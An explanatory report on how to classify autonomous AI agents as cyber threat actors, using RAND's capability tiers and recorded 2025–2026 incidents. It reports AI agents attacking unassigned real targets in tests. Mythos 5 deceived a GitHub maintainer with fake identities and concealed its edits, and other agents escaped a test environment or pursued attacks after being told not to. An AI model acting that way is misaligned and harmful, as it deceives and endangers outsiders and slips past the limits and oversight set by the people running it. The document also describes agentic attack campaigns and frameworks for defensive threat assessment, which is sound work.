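# Autonomous AI agents as a category of cyber threat actor

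## What attacker tiers measure, and the assumption an AI agent breaks

A threat actor is a person, a group or, on some views, a machine that carries out or directs attacks on computer systems. An attack that gets the actor into a system without permission is an intrusion. Threat actors range from a teenager running downloaded scripts to an intelligence agency with thousands of staff, and nobody can plan for each of them separately. Security assessors therefore use tier schemes, ranked lists of attacker types. An assessor who has chosen a tier knows roughly what a defence must withstand or what a test must measure.

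The people who drew up these schemes had human attackers in mind, but AI models can now attack networks too. An autonomous agent is an AI model with tools that chooses and carries out its next steps without a person approving each one. Its operator is the person or organisation that launches it and sets its goal. Its scaffold is the code and tools around the model that let it act, remember and pass work between copies. An operator who can pay for the computing time can also run a fleet, meaning many copies of the agent at the same time, whether or not they communicate.

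So an assessor has to answer a practical question: which human attacker does this agent, or this fleet, equal? A good deal hangs on the answer, including how much a company spends on defence and whether a developer releases a model. (Whether the agent itself counts as the threat actor, or only its operator does, is a separate dispute. The difficulty with tiers arises either way.)

### RAND's five tiers

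*Securing AI Model Weights*, published by the American research institute RAND (2024), sets out five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, to describe who might steal a model's weights, the learned numbers that make a trained model work. The scheme is unusually concrete and includes figures. Each level describes a single operation, including the people behind it, their skill, the time and money they spend, and the infrastructure and access they had beforehand. The table condenses the definitions, which *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprinted.

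| Tier | People and skill | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and prior access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise in security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person, broadly capable in security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure; no access |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced security professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; no access. Insiders have far fewer resources and less expertise, but significant access |
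| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people experienced in several fields, including human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure; state help such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access built over decades; the same state help |

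From OC1 to OC5, the headcount rises a thousandfold and the budget a millionfold. The titles are only illustrations, and where a title and a definition disagree, the definition applies. The tiers are cumulative, so an OC4 operation can do everything an OC3 operation can. RAND acknowledges that the scheme simplifies by combining differences in funding, expertise, workforce, access and infrastructure into one scale. A reader whose attacker matches no row exactly should pick the category that "best fits" and adjust the defence where the attacker differs from it.

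RAND's OC3 tier already groups two unlike attackers, a disgruntled senior researcher and a crime syndicate. The researcher has much less money and hacking skill but starts out inside the building. RAND put them together because defending against either takes a comparable investment, so the rank here follows the defender's costs more closely than any attribute of the attacker. This is a sensible way to build a tier, but it matters when classifying an attacker whose attributes fit different tiers.

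### Two schemes that score attributes separately

STIX 2.1, a standard format in which security teams exchange reports on attackers, has separate fields for skill and resources. OASIS (2025), the standards body that publishes it, lists seven levels of sophistication, from "none" to "strategic", for attackers who can plant flaws through a target's suppliers. It lists six levels of resources, from an individual to a government. OASIS separates the two because a highly skilled attacker may have very few resources, while a barely competent one may have the backing of a crime ring.

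Skill is less clearly separated from resources near the top of the skill list. An "innovator", the second-highest level, discovers zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the maker when someone exploits them. But OASIS also describes innovators as typically well-funded professionals working in teams, which brings headcount and money into what is supposed to be a measure of skill. A single agent that found zero-days on a small budget would match the skill in that description but not the funding or the teamwork.

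The STIX list of actor types describes individuals and groups, such as activists and terrorists, and has no entry for an AI agent. STIX also has a role called "agent", but that means any actor who executes attacks, on their own behalf or at someone else's direction. The lists are open, so a security team could add its own entry.

Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, took another approach. Duggan, Thomas and colleagues (2007), in *Categorizing Threat*, wanted intelligence agencies to be able to warn power companies about a dangerous group without revealing classified details. Their answer was a generic threat matrix with eight levels, of which level 1 is the most dangerous. An analyst scores a threat on six attributes and assigns it to the level whose profile it most resembles. Three of the attributes concern commitment:

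- intensity, meaning how far the attacker will go and what it will risk
- stealth
- time, meaning how long it can spend preparing

The other three concern resources:

- technical personnel
- knowledge, with separate scores for computer systems and physical ones
- access, meaning the ability to place a member inside a restricted system

Duggan and colleagues deliberately leave money off the list. They treat it as a multiplier because currencies change in value and a sum of money is hard to translate into capability.

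### Why one rank could stand for everything

Duggan and colleagues at Sandia first say that no attribute in their matrix inherently depends on another. A few pages later, they write that threats with more technical personnel will "necessarily" have greater intensity, knowledge and access, because more people create more opportunities. They add that an attacker of one or a few people will not have high knowledge, because it has little capacity to share information or run a research programme. They deserve some credit for writing this assumption down, since tier schemes in general rely on it. Skill, headcount, time and money tend to rise together in human groups, so one rank can stand for all of them.

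"Necessarily" is too strong even for people. In the Sandia matrix itself, a level 6 threat scores higher on knowledge than a level 7 threat (medium rather than low), even though it has one or a few people instead of tens of technical staff, and weeks to months to prepare instead of months to years. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes another exception, a small cell of home-grown extremists with real expertise and plenty of patience but little money or infrastructure.

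Still, the assumption holds up reasonably well as a rule of thumb about people, because skilled attackers want to be paid, and a hundred of them also need managers, premises and a year's funding. An organisation that can arrange all this can usually train recruits and write its own tools as well. An assessor can note exceptions beside the rank, much as RAND did with insiders.

These ties are weaker for an AI agent because software can be copied. Every copy of the model has the same skill, and adding copies takes computing time but no recruitment.

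In a hypothetical case, one operator rents a model and launches 100 copies against a company's network. Each copy works at the level of a capable professional who can exploit known flaws and use stolen passwords but can't find zero-days. The fleet runs nonstop for three days and costs $30,000. The operator started with no attack infrastructure and no access to the company.

| Attribute | The invented fleet | Tier it matches |
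|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 100 copies | OC4 |
| Budget | $30,000, above the OC2 ceiling of $10,000 | OC3 |
| Skill | Capable professional | OC2 |
| Elapsed time | Three days | OC1 |
| Prior infrastructure | None | OC1 |

Attackers can also be compared by total labour. A hundred copies working for 72 hours put in 7,200 hours, or 3.6 person-years at about 2,000 working hours a year. A fair reading of OC3 is ten professionals working for four months, which is 3.3 person-years, while an OC4 operation puts in 100. By this measure, the fleet puts in about as much labour as an OC3 operation, but in three days instead of four months.

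The conversion is unreliable, though, because an hour of a copy's work may not equal an hour of a person's. It may be worth more, since software can read and type faster than people. It may also be worth a lot less. Ten professionals bring different habits and ideas to a problem, while copies of one model can suffer correlated failure, where they all fail at the same point for the same reason. If 100 copies get stuck on the same well-configured login system, the operator gets no further than with one copy.

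The budget row can mislead too. RAND warns against judging states by the full cost of an attack, because a state reuses tools and infrastructure it has already paid for, so one more operation costs it comparatively little. An operator who rents a model similarly benefits from someone else's spending on training. In Sandia's definitions, Duggan and colleagues do not count expertise that a group buys from outside, so if the operator is the threat, the rented model's skill adds nothing to the operator's knowledge score. Their personnel levels also depend on how well the members communicate, so a hundred copies of a model that never exchange messages are a poor match for "Hundreds" and look more like 100 separate attackers of the smallest size.

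RAND defines each tier as the operations "roughly less capable than or comparable to" a certain human team. An assessor could therefore still apply the tiers to a fleet of agents by ignoring headcount and looking for the human team that could achieve the same results. This is probably the best way to use the tiers as they stand, but the matching team depends on the kind of attack. RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or routes to a model's weights, which include bribery, extortion and armed break-ins as well as stolen passwords and unpatched software. The invented fleet might match ten professionals at trying stolen passwords but be worse than any human team at bribing an employee. On a strict reading it could never be OC4, because OC4 operations use spies and people who can enter buildings.

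Throughput, endurance and depth of skill are separate qualities of an attacker. Throughput is how many targets or attempts it gets through in a given time. Endurance is how long it keeps working at a target without stopping. Depth of skill is the hardest step or best-defended target it can manage. The invented fleet has high throughput and moderate depth, a combination that a human group of 100 would rarely have.

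In people, endurance depends heavily on motive. OASIS gives the example of a vandal seeking notoriety, who may attack intensely and then lose interest and move on. An agent's endurance depends mostly on the operator's budget and on how well the scaffold keeps the agent on task. Endurance is easy to confuse with persistent access, which is a foothold in the victim's network that survives restarts and clean-up. An agent can spend a month attacking a login page without gaining such a foothold.

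RAND kept its five tiers of attacker capacity when Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the 2024 framework from model weights to algorithmic insights, meaning the techniques and know-how behind AI systems. They added six attack vectors, for a total of 44. AI attackers are a minor part of their work. In sorting experts' comments from a workshop and interviews, they used one label for attacks involving autonomous or agent-based systems and another for data leaks by a misaligned AI, meaning one with unintended behaviour. They also warn that a company's own AI tools can become a way in. For example, a coding assistant with broad access may show secrets to staff not authorised to see them. The tier definitions include none of this and are still based on the number of individuals, their experience and their budgets.

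### The right tier depends on its use

Assessors use tiers to set defences, choose test targets and set release thresholds, and they can reasonably place the invented fleet in a different tier for each purpose.

RAND pairs each attacker tier with a security level for defences. A level 1 system can probably stop OC1 operations, and a level 2 system can probably stop most OC2 operations. The pattern continues up to level 5, where RAND says only that a system could plausibly be claimed to stop most OC5 operations. To build the levels, RAND asked experts to rate how feasible each attack vector was for each tier, from 1 to 5. As a starting point, it placed each protective measure in the lowest level whose matching tier scored above 1 on the relevant attack. The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about the two state-run tiers, so placements near the top of the scale are less reliable.

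Those scores describe one operation against an average technology company with basic security. RAND notes that if many operations of the same tier are likely, the chance that at least one succeeds goes up. For a fleet of AI agents, this effect could matter more than the score, because 100 copies may amount to 100 attempts. The more independent the attempts are, the more they can make up for missing skill.

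Placing the invented fleet in too high a tier would also be a mistake, because it would lead a company to buy defenses it doesn't need. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, protecting a company's research against OC4 would involve radio shielding, acoustically isolated rooms, strict rules on foreign travel, and a requirement that staff report relationships. A company that placed the fleet at OC4 because it has 100 members would buy soundproof rooms even though the fleet cannot enter the building. For choosing defenses, OC2 or OC3 is probably a better placement, with an explicit allowance for the number of attempts.

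Testers often use a cyber range, a simulated network built for attack and defence tests. To find out whether an agent reaches OC3, they need a range that an OC2 attacker would fail to break. That choice depends on the attacker's depth of skill much more than on headcount. The number of attempts allowed also affects the result. Zhang asks whether five tries at a task or 100 better reflects the time and money that a real attacker can sustain, and argues that nobody can reliably interpret a test result without knowing which attacker the testers had in mind. That seems right, because a break-in after a single three-hour run is different evidence from one after 100 runs of three days each.

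Release thresholds are the least settled of the three uses. Many AI developers have published safety policies under which a dangerous enough capability triggers extra safeguards or holds back a release. Zhang collected every description of an attacker in the policies of twelve developers, as they stood on 21 April 2026. For cyberattacks, five of the twelve gave none. The others varied widely:

- Amazon referred to a moderately skilled actor with, for instance, an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber operations.
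- Microsoft wrote of low-skilled and low-to-medium skilled actors, as well as a well-resourced expert.
- Google DeepMind mentioned well-resourced state actors.
- Magic, a smaller developer, described a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing.

Magic's description is the most useful of these because it states skill, time and money separately. The skill belongs around OC1 or OC2, but the time and budget belong in OC3, so the attacker fits no row of RAND's table. Such an attacker is no longer strange once computing power can replace staff, and a single tier number would hide the worrying mismatch between its skill and its resources.

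For a release decision, the useful measure is often how much more an operator could do with the agent than without it. Suppose the operator of the invented fleet is an amateur who would otherwise be at OC1. The model gives that person professional technique and several person-years of work in three days. A state agency that rented the same fleet would gain much less, since it already employs people with those skills. The fleet's own placement would be the same in both cases, so a developer setting a threshold has to specify which kind of operator it has in mind.

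## Decide whether to classify the operator or the agent

Before choosing a tier, an assessor has to decide whether to classify the operator or the agent. An amateur and a state agency that rent the same fleet of agents get different amounts of help from it, but both choose its targets. In 2026, however, several agents attacked systems that nobody had told them to attack. In those cases, an assessor learns little about the attacker from a description of the operator.

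### Three outcomes and four facts

The decision depends on who chose the target, who approved the steps, who could stop the agent, and who gains. These facts sort cases into three types. In the first, a person uses the agent as a directed tool. In a delegated operation, a person sets a goal and leaves the agent to pursue it. In an unassigned attack, the agent attacks something nobody told it to attack.

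| | Directed tool | Delegated operation | Unassigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the target? | A person | A person, by name or by type | The agent |
| Who approved the steps? | A person, as they came up | Nobody, or a person at a few checkpoints | Nobody |
| Who could stop it? | The operator, by withholding approval | The operator, if watching | The operator, after noticing; possibly nobody |
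| Who gains? | The operator | The operator | Often nobody |
| **Who goes into the tier?** | The operator, with the skill the agent adds | The operator, at the level the agent reaches unsupervised | The agent, with its scaffold, permissions and budget |

The classification depends most on who chose the target. If the operator's instructions cover the system under attack, the operator is the threat actor, however much of the work the agent did. When criminals and states launch campaigns with agents, people pick the victims, so these campaigns count as tool use or delegated operations.

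Whether that operator approves each step affects how the assessor measures them. A person who approves each step has to recognise a good one, so their judgement limits the operation. An amateur who delegates may understand nothing the agent does, in which case their skill is a poor guide to the tier.

Whether someone can stop an agent mainly affects how long the threat will last. Knowing who gained from an attack helps investigators check the operator's explanation. A thief could claim that an agent chose to target a bank by itself, but if the money reached the thief's account, an investigator should look more closely at the instructions the thief gave the agent.

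Vague goals make this classification harder. An operator who gives an agent hacking tools and tells it to make money hasn't named a victim, but hasn't ruled out theft either. A reasonable test is whether a competent human contractor with the same brief would think the target was allowed. If an outsider takes over an agent's command channel and redirects the agent, the outsider becomes the operator because they chose the new target.

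### Mythos 5 and the software project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, encountered an unassigned attack in July 2026. Its staff had challenged agents to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, they ran the test 122 times with seven models. They deliberately left internet access on and switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking.

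In ten of those runs, an agent acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's model Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to solve the challenge through a real software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It researched the project's maintainers, submitted a malicious code change and created fake identities to press a maintainer into approving it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

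AISI's staff had chosen a target inside a simulated network, but the agent chose to target the software project. Nobody approved its steps. AISI could stop the agent and ended all the runs within an hour of an alert about unusual traffic, but the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier. Nobody stood to gain more than a solved challenge. The agent therefore belongs in the tier, probably at about OC2, because one capable professional could have done everything described here.

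AISI's setup contributed to this behaviour. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to wrongly conclude that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its limits. Nobody had told it to avoid social engineering, which means manipulating people to get access. But AISI also found this behaviour in runs where the agent had all the instructions it needed. A human contractor with the same instructions would be unlikely to think they were allowed to deceive a stranger.

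Mythos 5 also described the people it was attacking as simulated. If that was a reasonable mistake, the incident looks more like a badly labelled exercise than an agent picking its own victim. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI, 2026) tested this explanation. During long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers edited that summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. Then they let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access.

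After about four edits on average, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked directly, that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But it still attacked in every sample, even after 16 edits. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Mythos 5 often had bad reasons for calling the maintainer simulated. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. All the clearly invalid reasons that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and so supported carrying on with the task. They call this "motivated reasoning". It makes the innocent explanation much weaker, though their evidence comes largely from the model's own written reasoning and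 answers, which may not reflect what drove its behaviour.

They also put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and recorded how often each one tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four did so in 1% or less.

These rates are hard to apply to real networks. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tools were returning fabricated results, so it might act differently in a real test. Anthropic's newer models attacked less than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that their behaviour was being tested. Still, Mythos 5 is clearly not the only model that attacks outsiders unasked.

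Four other incidents are closer to the boundary. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers tests in which Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), one test asked Opus 4.7 to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. When the model couldn't reach the fictional target, it found the real site and broke into it.

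The testers had literally named the target, but they plainly didn't mean the real website, and its owner needed a defence against the agent whatever they meant. The attack was still unassigned, but it is weaker evidence than the AISI case of what an agent does with accurate information. Anthropic called its July incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, according to Forkast, a trade news site.

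### Why one report calls agents both tools and actors

By contrast, a March 2026 report on highly autonomous cyber-capable agents (HACCAs) treats a HACCA as a tool while its operators control it. The agent becomes a new threat actor if they permanently lose the ability to direct, modify and shut it down. That could happen because the agent pursues the wrong goal, an adversary hijacks it, or many agents interact in ways nobody predicted.

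Software has escaped its makers before without becoming a threat actor. Stuxnet, a worm aimed at Iranian nuclear facilities, infected computers in several other countries. Analysts still profile the people behind it because they wrote the code by which it spread. Mythos 5 is a different case. Nobody at AISI or Anthropic wrote a plan for it to invent GitHub users, so a profile of either organisation would not have warned the maintainer about what was coming.

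Permanent loss of control is a much stricter criterion than an attack that no one assigned. Mythos 5 does not meet the stricter criterion, because AISI could and did end the runs. But the maintainer had to deal with the malicious code before AISI noticed anything, so the looser criterion is more useful to a defender. The stricter one helps determine whether a threat will outlast its operator.

#### The OC3 floor

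The HACCA paper sets a minimum capability of OC3, RAND's tier for crime syndicates, for two reasons. First, attackers at OC3 move from opportunistic break-ins to coordinated campaigns that can badly damage well-defended targets, as in the 2021 attack on the US fuel company Colonial Pipeline. Second, operations become useful to states at this tier, for instance for high-priority espionage or for gaining access to infrastructure ahead of a conflict.

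Both reasons concern the size of the consequences. They make OC3 a sensible point for governments to start worrying, but they don't help decide whether the operator or the agent belongs in the tier. Mythos 5 tried to deceive a stranger with methods that an OC2 attacker could use. Axios reported that the models in the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. An assessor who treated agents as threat actors only from OC3 upwards would have missed all these cases.

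#### The forecast for 2028 to 2030

The same researchers estimated that HACCAs might become feasible between 2028 and 2030. They took as their target an agent that succeeds half the time at tasks that would take a human professional a month, or about 192 working hours. Then they extended two trends:

- **Software tasks.** GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, could manage tasks of about 6.6 hours at that success rate, and the figure was doubling roughly every seven months. Reaching 192 hours takes 4.9 doublings, or 34 months, which gives late 2028.
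- **Hacking tasks.** The best models managed about 1 hour 20 minutes in mid-2025, and the figure was doubling roughly every eight months. Reaching 192 hours takes 7.2 doublings, or 57 months, which gives the second quarter of 2030.

The researchers call this a rough sketch, and the dates change a lot with the assumptions. If a HACCA needs to handle six-month tasks, the window shifts to between 2030 and early 2032. The dates also depend on how reliable the agent must be. At an 80% success rate, GPT-5.2 could manage software tasks of only 55 minutes. If that figure also doubles every seven months, it reaches 192 hours in mid-2030 instead of late 2028. Easy retries favor earlier dates, because an attacker who can try an exploit many times may need it to work only once.

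Since March, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* has reported a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. By May, a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview had completed both of AISI's cyber ranges, one in 6 of 10 attempts and the other in 3 of 10, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. No model had completed the second range before. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agent had escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials and a zero-day to break into the AI company Hugging Face.

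None of this can be converted precisely into task hours. But the forecast looks too late on skill, because an agent that can find a zero-day and break into a company without direction already has much of the offensive skill that the forecast placed years away. Endurance is harder to judge. AISI dates the unsanctioned activity in its tests to 25–28 July, and the agents ran on AISI's own machines. This is much less demanding than obtaining their own computing power and keeping a campaign going for months.

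### The Diamond Model, corner by corner

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), written through Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, contains a full threat-actor profile for an uncontrolled agent. Its focus is detecting such agents from public information. It excludes attacks that people direct, on the grounds that the threat actor is then human.

Their profile uses the Diamond Model, which security analysts use to describe an intrusion in terms of its adversary, capability, infrastructure and victim. The model suits a poorly understood attacker because analysts can fill in some parts and leave others blank. The main profile describes a hypothetical agent that escapes its developer and gathers resources. The table compares it with the AISI case.

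| Corner | The escaped agent profiled by Bollinger and colleagues | Mythos 5 in AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | An advanced model, perhaps with copies that share its goals. It preserves itself in order to pursue them | Mythos 5 in nine runs, each trying to complete an assigned challenge |
| Capability | Coding, planning and persuasive messages, all of which improve with more computing power | Malicious code, fake identities, hidden instructions for AI coding assistants |
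| Infrastructure | The developer's computers, then outside computing that it might pay for with cryptocurrency | AISI's virtual machines, the Tor anonymity network, GitHub accounts |
| Victim | The developer, then cloud providers and the public | Software maintainers and other GitHub users |

Analysts can fill in the capability corner much as they do for people, because they can list what the attacker did without knowing why. Infrastructure may reveal more about an agent than about a person. An agent that runs on a leading commercial model has to send each reasoning step through one of a few cloud providers, and Bollinger and colleagues consider that traffic the most reliable place to look. The advantage shrinks if the agent runs on its own hardware.

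The victim corner differs between the two agents. The escaped agent doesn't target anyone in particular and harms whoever owns the resources it takes, while Mythos 5 researched individual maintainers because their project looked like a route to its goal. Defenders can use this to anticipate the victims of an agent like Mythos 5, who are likely to include people whose code or accounts might connect to its assigned target.

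The model's "adversary" element is hard to apply to an agent. Analysts normally identify a human group through its associates, communications and ideology, and an agent has none of these. Bollinger and colleagues propose the agent's lineage as a partial substitute, meaning its developer, its training and the setting in which it was deployed. They add that an AI's intent depends on training that outsiders may not be able to see.

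Even counting the attackers is difficult. AISI launched the runs separately, but one agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Counting those runs as nine attackers would overstate their independence, while counting them as one would imply coordination that nobody had set up.

The word "adversary" fits even less well in the second profile, an agent with authorised access to an institution's systems. The example is a military logistics system that optimises for efficiency until front-line units run short of supplies. Everyone knows which system made the decisions, but it is hard to recognise that its behaviour has become harmful. Calling the system an adversary adds very little. The institution needs to examine the targets it set and the oversight it provided.

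For an unassigned attack, the best entry in the adversary corner is probably a configuration, including the model version, scaffold, permissions and instructions. The version alone can make a large difference to behavior. In the simulated challenges, Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in only 0.3% of runs, though its greater awareness of being tested may explain some of the gap between it and its predecessor, Mythos 5.

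When Bollinger and colleagues published their paper on 23 June 2026, they noted that they could not check their frameworks against real incidents because nobody had confirmed any. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion four weeks later, and AISI published its report on 4 August. While gathering further records in August, Anthropic discovered that an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained access to an outside system in January, before the paper came out. However, the AISI and Anthropic cases don't involve an agent that escaped and built up its own resources, so they leave the main profile largely untested.

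### Objections about intent and responsibility

Calling software a threat actor can suggest that it has intentions. The Record, a security news site, wrote that Mythos 5 "decided on its own" to pursue the attack, which could easily lead a reader to picture a malicious mind. Bollinger and colleagues accept that such language can imply more than the evidence supports. They keep it because analysts already share the vocabulary, and they don't claim that machines have intentions as people do.

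Investigators can make the three-way decision without establishing intent. They can take "the agent chose the target" to mean that the target appears in the agent's output and falls outside what its instructions covered, which they can check in the logs. The tier itself mostly concerns what an attacker can do.

Intent matters more for predicting the next victim. Analysts rely on motive when the attacker is a person. For agents, they can use measured attack rates instead, but these cover only tested situations, while a motive such as greed is some guide to new ones. Asking the model is a poor alternative, because Mythos 5 could answer correctly that an attack would harm a real person and then carry it out.

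A more practical objection is that a separate category for agents could hide the people responsible. A developer could describe a break-in as the work of a rogue AI, as if no person had caused it. An operator could give an agent a vague goal and broad access, then deny responsibility for what it did.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI is an early test of this worry. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes an AI system that hacked another company "on its own", but the defendant is OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta, who filed the suit on 16 November 2026, argues that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and is therefore a public nuisance under state law. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

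The state also accuses OpenAI of unfair and unlawful business practices. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the complaint's allegations that company officials told Bonta's office they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that OpenAI withheld details from investigators. An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He added that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

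These are allegations, and the suit doesn't settle who is liable. But it shows that a government can pursue the developer even when the agent is said to have acted alone. The state treats loss of control as part of its case against the company.

The objection still has some force, because people may repeat a short tier label without the rest of the record. The best reply is to record the attacker and the responsible parties separately. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from AI, already does something close to this. Its entry on the AISI incident names OpenAI and Anthropic as developers and AISI as the deployer. Separate fields list the people allegedly harmed and the models.

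Separate fields also help an investigator see which human decisions went wrong. AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose, so it needed to reconsider a policy. In the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, the access came from a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), so that company needed to find a technical mistake. An assessor who wrote only "autonomous agent, OC2" would not record this difference.

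## Build the agent's profile from real intrusions

An operator who delegates an attack belongs in a tier at the level the agent reaches unsupervised. Reports of real intrusions are the obvious place to look for that level, but security companies tend to write them as stories, with the most striking number in the headline. An assessor can make them comparable by filling in the same six entries for each campaign:

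- throughput: over a stated period, with successes counted separately
- number of copies: how many ran at once, and whether they shared what they found
- endurance: the longest single run, not the length of the whole campaign
- depth of skill: counting only steps that the agent finished without a person's help
- stealth: who could have noticed the agent, and how soon
- ways of failing: where the agent got stuck or went wrong, and what the operator did about it

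"Unknown" is an acceptable entry, and often the right one. The assessor should also record what people did in the campaign, to avoid crediting the agent with their work.

### What people still did in each campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes GTG-1002, a group that the company attributes to the Chinese state. In September 2025 Anthropic caught the group using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions.

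The group's scaffold split each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to several instances of the model. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, such as scanning networks, writing exploits, testing stolen passwords and sorting data. People still made four decisions:

- which organisations to target
- whether to move from scanning a target to attacking it
- whether to use stolen passwords to reach further systems
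- what data to take and keep

These decisions took little time. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to 10 minutes reviewing and approving the plan. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, while the operator spent five to 20 minutes. The operator's share of the time in these examples was between about 1% and 14%.

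But the operator could have stopped the attack at any of those approvals. The 80 to 90% figure measures how much of the work the agent did, and an assessor who reads it as a measure of control will overrate the agent's independence. Anthropic inferred the figure from the tempo, volume and pattern of requests and did not publish the calculation. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) covers outside researchers' doubts.

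People also did some of the hacking in a set of campaigns from July to September 2026. Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, tracked these for Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026) reports that there were more than ten. In each, a person first provided a web shell, a hidden program that lets an attacker run commands on a web server. An agent then explored the network, collected passwords and moved to other machines, while the person still gave some orders, such as to go after the payment system. These profiles count the initial break-in towards the operator's skill, not the agent's.

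The operators did much less in a campaign that Unit 42 reported on 12 November. They used Cairn, an open-source framework for penetration testing, which normally means breaking into a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Zorz (2026), in *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework*, writes that they often typed little more than a domain name and a one-line goal. Cairn then ran a model in a loop. Each time, the model reviewed the established facts and picked one action, and Cairn recorded the result as a new fact. The loop ended when the model judged the goal met or ran out of options, or when the operator stopped it.

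The attackers ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September, and got into or took data from ten. Unit 42 believes that one operator or a small team ran all the operations, and has moderate confidence that the purpose was intelligence collection linked to China. The successes varied in scale. At a US teachers' union, the framework logged access to more than a million member records. At a defence-policy programme, the attackers took about 500 user records from a registration system that the programme had left open. For one semiconductor supplier, somebody had already collected network addresses and shared passwords and loaded them into the agent's task.

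The September 2026 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, a quarterly review of how attackers use AI, describes a campaign by a group that was apparently after money. The group broke into an organisation's cloud systems. It then built a scaffold from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt, agent instructions and prepared playbooks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*. The agents fixed their own errors and rotated network addresses without an operator. They compromised thousands of third-party credentials in less than six hours.

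In that edition, Google had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous attack pipeline against real targets, but it had by the November edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). Its researchers found a framework on an exposed server and named it exploit_agent. The code changes in a software patch can reveal the flaw it repairs. Otto (2026) explains in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the framework compared popular web software before and after each patch, drafted an exploit and ran it, all without human approval.

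The server also held stolen data, which pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites as victims. Comments in Russian suggest that a Russian speaker set the system up, but Google did not name a group or a state. Before the attacks started, somebody built the framework and connected it to several models, and a comment in its settings file marks where the user should enter the access keys. It was a delegated operation in which people chose a type of target and software found the individual victims.

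Google also saw attackers use two open-source frameworks. One attacker used Cairn during an intrusion in the US aerospace sector. Another ran a customised platform built on PentAGI from late August to early October and scanned many organisations in Asia for weaknesses (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*). A scan is weaker evidence of skill than a break-in. The aerospace intrusion might be part of the Cairn campaign that Unit 42 described, so an assessor shouldn't count them as two independent cases without checking.

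### Filling in the entries

GTG-1002 and the Cairn campaign have enough detail for a fairly full profile.

| Entry | GTG-1002, 2025 | Cairn campaign, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Throughput | About 30 targets, a handful of successes | At least 19 targets within two weeks, 10 successes |
| Number of copies | Several at once; total unknown | Several at once; total unknown |
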